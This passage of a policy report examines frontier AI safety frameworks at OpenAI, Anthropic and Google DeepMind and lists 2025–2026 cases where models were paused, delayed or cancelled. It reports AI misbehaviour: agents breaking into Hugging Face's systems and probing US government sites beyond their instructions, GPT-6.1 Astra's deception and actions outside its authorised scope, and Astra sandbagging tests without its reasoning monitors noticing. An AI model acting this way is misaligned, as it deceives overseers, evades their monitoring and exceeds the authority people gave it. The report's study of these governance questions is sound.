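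Ethics committees sent back most of the applications they received, so they clearly do more than sign forms. That doesn't establish that they protected anyone. The 2015 shares don't show what the committees asked for, since a reworded leaflet and the removal of a dangerous procedure would each count as one changed application. The Health Research Authority gave a final opinion on 26% fewer applications in 2024 than in 2018, but the total alone doesn't show whether researchers were avoiding review or doing fewer studies.

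## What frontier AI thresholds require a company to do

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on dangerous abilities in its AI models. The company reviews its own work under this policy, since it writes the rule, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. In virus research and foreign investment, by contrast, government panels review projects that belong to others.

Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The company tests a model for abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a capability threshold. If the model has reached it, the company must put certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft of the model. Someone senior then decides whether those safeguards are good enough for the model to move to the next stage. *Common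 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists commitments to test at set times and to avoid underestimating what a model can do, since a weak test could let a dangerous model through.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. A High ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

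| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
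| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it with strong security controls. For the first two kinds of ability, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model with High cybersecurity ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Training can continue while OpenAI builds most of these protections, so the main gate is at release.

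At the Critical threshold, the gate applies earlier, during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is a hold, but OpenAI sets the condition for ending it. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

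OpenAI had the model before it made the update. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, named Astra as the company's first Critical model and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It also explained that Critical safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A company that defines a standard when it already has the model may, in good faith, choose one that the model meets. Participants in the valve experiment similarly gave more weight to the factors with good results. OpenAI could reply that nobody in 2025 knew enough about the attacks Astra could carry out to write a useful standard.

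OpenAI acted before it was certain. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical level and was pausing work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. The framework calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so doubt about the test doesn't have to delay the response.

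The Critical threshold for self-improvement may be the hardest to apply in time. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI could confirm this, which the framework calls a lagging indicator, only after months of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. The leading indicator is a research agent better than human scientists, which OpenAI would have to recognise without a numerical test.

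### Who decides at OpenAI

Before release, OpenAI compares a model's scores on automated tests with warning levels it set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. It considers all the evidence, so a score above a warning level doesn't by itself mean the model has crossed a threshold.

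If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report, on safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of release. These listed options amount to a pass, a hold and a conditional pass, and don't include ending the project. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

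The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees the process and can reverse a decision. If the chief executive released a model against the group's advice and the committee didn't intervene, that would be a waiver. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, which would make such a waiver harder to hide inside the company.

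OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

A critical review of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it better organised than its predecessor but not "much of a commitment". The reviewer objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves most of the decision to whoever judges what is sufficient.

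### The revision promised in August 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release and reflect what future models could do. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), much of the document dated from 2023.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, but it has published parts of what might go into one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. This would add a gate during training that doesn't depend on a capability threshold. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

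OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The assessors can supply better evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

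It is less clear who does the work internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's change from a commitment to a plan

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still explicitly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Each threshold required a numbered set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level.

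Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment. For each threshold, the policy now lists separately what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk reliably low. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much the lists can differ. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. For example, if developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, they make a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years of gains in one year,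 an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

At that point, the industry list calls for a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also calls for controls that would stop even the company's chief executive from misusing the model. Anthropic's list includes ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Anthropic can take all of these steps while development continues.

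Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't show that the danger was real. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and come to favour competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

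These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to following the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

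The case against the change is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic gave up the promise for those conditions. It could have kept the promise as the default and added an exception, as OpenAI did. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards before it lowers its own, whereas Anthropic takes on the stricter duty only once it is confident that its competitors are careful.

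Ambiguity is also a weak reason for dropping a commitment to stop. When a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, a company can treat the result as a failure, and Anthropic reports that it did this under the old policy by adding the safeguards anyway. The point about impossible safeguards is stronger, because a company that has promised something it can't do will eventually have to stop indefinitely, break the promise or redefine it. Anthropic argues that it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that being open about the problem was better. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months that describes any gap between its protections and the industry recommendations.

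### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's (2026) change log shows how easily a company can adjust its own rules. In 2024 the company reported finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025 it narrowed its third-level security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it began applying that level's safeguards to a model.

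Anthropic has issued four more versions since 3.0. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research and confirmed that Anthropic could still pause whenever it chose. The company delayed a release by six weeks that November. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body connected to Anthropic's governance, to request outside reviews of risk reports and required it to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

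By contrast, the Trust's new powers make the process somewhat more independent. Anthropic also publicly grades itself on a list of safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic calls these goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one wouldn't stop a model. It also plans to publish a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

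### Google DeepMind and the wider field

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for abilities such as cyberattack and help with weapons. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. For models that could speed up AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale internal use. DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether it adopts them may depend on what other developers do, so all three companies leave themselves some room to do less if their competitors do less.

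The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

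Almost all of the companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, and most did not say at what level of ability they would pause development. The study also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments. The criteria measure what a company has written down, and a cautious company could have a vague policy, so a low score doesn't prove that a threshold will fail to stop a model. But the missing pause thresholds matter, because a gatekeeper who has not written down when to stop can always argue for continuing. The study appeared before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so its scores don't reflect it.

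### Were these policies ever a conditional pause?

People who worry about AI risk disagreed about responsible scaling policies from the start. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that these policies were a practical form of pause. He reasoned that campaigners for an immediate halt had to explain what would allow development to resume, while a scaling policy stated the condition in advance. He also thought companies and governments might accept a rule that applied only once a model became dangerous.

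Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the policies, unlike those in other dangerous industries, didn't set a numerical level of acceptable risk. He also objected that the word "scaling" made continued growth the default. On this view, a company could reassure governments with a policy that left it wide discretion about when to stop.

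Later events have supported part of each argument. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, though the policy's influence on those companies is hard to separate from other pressures on them. But Anthropic removed the commitment to pause before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking the commitment. Campos had objected that the company would keep control of the condition, and version 3.0 shows that it did.

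### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and each violation of the law can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish safety plans, and to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, under criteria they define themselves. The European Commission can go further than the American states by requiring a company to restrict or withdraw a model under the EU's AI Act.

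The state laws mostly require companies to keep their own promises, so their effect depends on which promises are legally binding. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law and the EU code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses these laws in a separate compliance framework. The legal duty therefore probably applies to the compliance documents, and a company that ignored a stricter rule in its voluntary policy might not break the law.

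The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its framework, which few outsiders can do now. The accord still lets each company decide whether to release a model.

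Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug makers need approval from the FDA. None of the three was law by early December, and most measures in another, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to begin.

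### How the thresholds compare with earlier gates

Four features helped make older gates binding: a measurable test, a gatekeeper who doesn't benefit from a pass, limits on waivers, and a rule the gatekeeper can't rewrite. These ratings of the two companies' voluntary frameworks are judgements based on the written rules.

| Feature | FDA drug approval | Nunn-McCurdy Act | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
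| Measurable test | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Independent gatekeeper | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Limits on waivers | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Rule protected from rewriting | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Both AI companies run tests with numerical scores but use the scores only to inform a judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The Pentagon's percentages leave less room for argument, but they also produce false alarms and apply only to cost.

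On independence, the AI companies resemble the Pentagon more than the FDA. OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's Trust provide some distance from the people who want to launch, and outside assessors provide more, but none of them has to approve a model before its release. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Yet its policy didn't require any outsider to agree when it argued in August 2026 that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the safeguards in its own 186-page report were followed, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

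The Secretary of Defense can also waive a stop, but must certify five findings to Congress. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisory group without a similar certification, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Anthropic has less need for waivers because the stricter safeguards are only recommendations.

The clearest difference between AI thresholds and the older gates is that AI companies can rewrite their own rules. Only Congress can change the percentages in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, and a drug company can't edit the FDA's standards. OpenAI's leadership approves changes to its framework after advice from a group it appointed. Anthropic has revised its policy five times in 2026 alone. California's 30-day rule requires a company to explain a change to its legal framework but doesn't stop it from making one just before a model reaches the threshold.

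## What happened when AI models reached a gate

OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns four years before it had a written threshold. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text in plausible English, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages, found no strong evidence of misuse, and released the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

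The table lists the main publicly known cases at OpenAI and Anthropic since May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its third-level safeguards to a model. Later models reached the same thresholds, but the table includes only the first at each level. The trigger is a capability threshold if tests of a dangerous ability prompted the response, an alignment test if the model misbehaved in testing, and an incident if it misbehaved against real outside systems. The trigger is company discretion if the developer held something back and neither these triggers nor a government request explains the decision.

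| Date | Model | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | Company discretion | Release of the full model | 264 days | Full release in November 2019 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Capability threshold (weapons) | Nothing known | – | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Jul 2025 | gpt-oss | Company discretion | Release | About 3 weeks | Release in August 2025 |
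| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Capability threshold (biology, High) | Nothing known | – | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Capability threshold (cyber, High) | Nothing known | – | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Company discretion | General release | 8–12 weeks | Safer version, Fable 5, in June |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Government request | Wider access | Unclear | General use by September |
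| Jul 2026 | OpenAI models in training | Incident | Some frontier training | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 7 Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Capability threshold (cyber, Critical) | Some internal work and parts of the release | Up to 27 days | Restricted release on 3 September |
| 25 Sep 2026 | OpenAI models in training | Incident | Training of the latest models | About 4 weeks | Training resumed by 23 October |
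| 28 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment test | Release | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Disclosed 30 Nov 2026 | Several Anthropic models | Company discretion | General release | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Disclosed 30 Nov 2026 | An Anthropic model | Company discretion | Full internal use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Company discretion | Start of pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Planned start in January 2027 |

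Excluding GPT-2, there are 13 cases. Five came from company discretion, four from capability thresholds, two from incidents, one from an alignment test and one from a government request. Nothing visibly stopped in three of the four threshold cases, so a capability threshold explains only one of the ten cases in which a company stopped, delayed or restricted something.

This comparison is slightly biased against the thresholds. Companies announce when a model reaches a new threshold even if the model then goes ahead, but they don't announce when they consider holding a model back and decide against it. The known discretionary cases are therefore all stops.

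### Thresholds passed with safeguards ready

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its third-level safeguards, including filters for dangerous biological questions and better protection against theft. It could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. OpenAI did much the same in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as its first model with High ability in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first with High ability in cybersecurity.

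All three were conditional passes, and neither company reported a delay. One reason is that they had time to prepare. OpenAI published its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the threshold. Building safeguards early takes staff and computing power but can avoid a late release, so the threshold may have constrained the companies without affecting their release dates. The companies might also have built most of these filters anyway to avoid a scandal.

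In July 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, would miss its planned launch the following week because the company needed to run more safety tests. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn the model once people had downloaded it. The tests included training a version to be as harmful as possible and checking whether it reached the High threshold. It didn't, and OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

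### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The document, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, was Anthropic's first system card for a model it had decided not to offer to the general public. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic gave it to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity.

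Anthropic's own policy did not require it to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's assessment under the policy covered known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models acting against their developers' intentions, and automated research. The company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in all four, and thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It assessed cyberattacks, the reason for holding the model back, in a separate part of the document. Once Mythos Preview proved much more capable than its predecessor, the policy required only a published discussion of how the new model changed the company's risk assessment.

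The closest call under the policy was on the threshold for automated research. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the trend in earlier models, which could have meant that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic attributed the gain to other causes and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A different conclusion might not have stopped the model either, because Anthropic can keep developing a model while taking every step that version 3.0 of the policy commits it to take on its own.

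Mythos Preview did have to pass one new gate. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed and went into internal use on 24 February. Anthropic found some problems in its safety processes only after staff were using the model. A day is a short time to test for rare behaviour, and Anthropic described the most worrying actions of early versions as rare.

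In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a safer version of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, calling that launch "deliberately more conservative". General customers waited between 8 and 12 weeks after the April announcement for a model of this kind. Anthropic never published an intended date for releasing Mythos Preview generally, so any delay may not have been as long as the wait.

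A case like this is hard to interpret. Anthropic's managers spotted a danger that their written rule would have let through, which is a point in favour of discretion. But NASA's managers had the same discretion the night before Challenger flew and decided to launch. A company that chooses to hold back one model is not obliged to hold back the next, and outsiders have no criterion for checking its decision.

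### Astra

Astra is the only model that a capability threshold has visibly slowed. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It introduced new security controls, including isolated test environments and restricted network access, and stopped only the internal work that didn't yet meet them. This pause was narrower than the halt to further development that OpenAI's framework requires once a model has actually reached the threshold.

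Stronger evidence came over the next three weeks. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. Human experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

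OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and approved its safeguards in the same announcement on 1 September, so officially the model never had to wait for safeguards after being rated Critical. OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra four days earlier, on 28 August. The rule that would have halted development never took effect, because OpenAI had already waited when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. The single announcement also gave outsiders no chance to object to the standard for safeguards before OpenAI applied it.

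The release on 3 September came with several limits:

- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and OpenAI planned to extend this to other defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters and account checks to catch some of the rest.
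- A monitoring system watched for unauthorised actions whenever the model used tools. It could stop a task partway through, including a legitimate one.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitoring used significant computing power, and the company expected the safeguards to get in the way of some honest users at launch. A company would normally avoid both, so the gate probably constrained even the part of the launch that went ahead on time.

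OpenAI also released Astra with a weakness that it had found and not fixed. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Capability thresholds rely on tests, so a model that did this without being told to could be rated below a threshold it had actually crossed. OpenAI saw the behaviour only when it asked for it, and found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Even so, this is the kind of known weakness that the Shuttle's managers gradually came to accept.

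OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, but the length of the delay is unknown because the original release date isn't public. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. If OpenAI had meant to launch Astra in late August, the warning delayed it by about a week. The whole safety effort may have set OpenAI back more than 27 days, because the slowdown had started earlier. That same week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

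### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately.

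This is the only clear kill in the table, and the trigger was not a dangerous ability. A model can be deceptive without reaching any of the framework's thresholds. The framework may still have played an indirect role. When OpenAI rated the first Astra as Critical, it wrote that a model with such cyber ability also needed to meet a very high standard of alignment. A less well-behaved successor with the same ability would have had trouble meeting that standard. OpenAI's public explanation mentioned a safety bar but not the framework, so "alignment test" is the safer label.

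Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That ability makes a model more useful when it stays within its instructions and more dangerous when it doesn't, so the model was commercially attractive for nearly the same reason that it failed. By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up something that customers would have paid for.

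OpenAI didn't lose much by cancelling GPT-6.1, though. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers got their next upgrade roughly two to six weeks after the October launch OpenAI had planned. A drug company that cancels a candidate usually loses years of work. An AI company that updates its models every month or two can probably reuse most of the work on a cancelled version, and its customers still have the previous one. The cancellation was in effect a delay of a few weeks. How much of the work on GPT-6.1 went into GPT-6.2 isn't public, but such a short gap suggests that OpenAI didn't start over.

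Academics who commented for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, thought such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it odd that anyone was debating this, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's standard was strict or whether GPT-6.1 Astra fell so far short of it that any company would have stopped.

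### OpenAI's two training pauses

Both pauses followed incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs resumed first, under stricter controls, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. If that hold began in July, it lasted at least four weeks.

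On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Hours later it paused the training of its latest models. The company said it would resume once it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Four weeks later, on 23 October, it announced that training had resumed (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). By then it had tightened security and barred internet access.

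The two pauses took up about six weeks of the four months from July to October, not counting the longer hold on the largest run. They were much less selective than the gate in the Preparedness Framework. Like the government's 2014 pause on virus research, they stopped a whole category of work, including runs that had caused no trouble. Unlike that pause, they ended when OpenAI, which had imposed them on itself, was satisfied. Neither pause stopped OpenAI from selling models, and it released two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week the second pause began.

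The framework probably would not have led to these pauses without the incidents. Neither pause required a model to cross a threshold, and the first began before OpenAI had publicly said it suspected that Astra was Critical. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the August slowdown, during which OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, as a response to a model escaping its test environment. OpenAI seems to have responded faster to visible harm to someone else than to a test score.

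### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed three separate delays, which news reports mixed up. One was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge quantities of text. According to the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted the extra time to work on the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the same account. Johnson wrongly described the six-week delay as a delay to the release of the company's latest model. Anthropic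 delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than it could meet at the time, not because of an incident.

The other two delays affected models that already existed. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls. Amodei didn't name the models or give the dates or lengths of the delays.

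Stopping before pretraining is unusual. Most gates in these frameworks come after a company has paid for the model and knows what it can do, when stopping could mean losing a finished product. By stopping before the run, Anthropic kept its computing power free for other work and risked only time. Amodei describes the lost time as a competitive disadvantage, since American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

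Anthropic is also trying out a small gate of its own at the end of training. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei has proposed writing this kind of speed limit into law. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

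### How many releases this affected

To work out how often gates stop models, we need to know how many models they could have stopped. The two companies made at least 23 major releases between May 2025 and November 2026, counting models launched together as one release and excluding minor updates.

| Company | May–December 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.2 |
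| Anthropic | Claude 4 (Opus and Sonnet), Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |

Twenty-five models reached a release decision, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, which never had a general release. Safety concerns delayed, restricted or ended the release of five (20%): gpt-oss, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. One of the 25 (4%) was killed. A capability threshold delayed one model, and three more crossed a new threshold with safeguards already in place.

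The share rose from 1 of 10 in 2025 to 4 of 15 in 2026, although with numbers this small, a single case moves the 2026 figure by seven percentage points. The rise is consistent with the models' growing abilities, and the incidents of summer 2026 probably made both companies more careful.

The share of 5 releases in 25 is uncertain. Anthropic's unnamed launches would add at least two to the five, raising the share to at least 7 of 25, or 28%, if the 25 already include those models. What counts as a major release is also subjective, and a broader definition would lower the share. For example, ten more releases with no more stops would make it 5 of 35, or 14%. Safety concerns therefore visibly affected somewhere between one release in seven and a little over one in four. These figures exclude the training pauses, which stopped work on several models at once and were not tied to a single release.

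### Delays for other reasons

AI models are often late for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Elon Musk promised xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024 and launched it in February 2025. He later postponed Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to early 2026, while xAI was still building the data centre where it planned to train the model.

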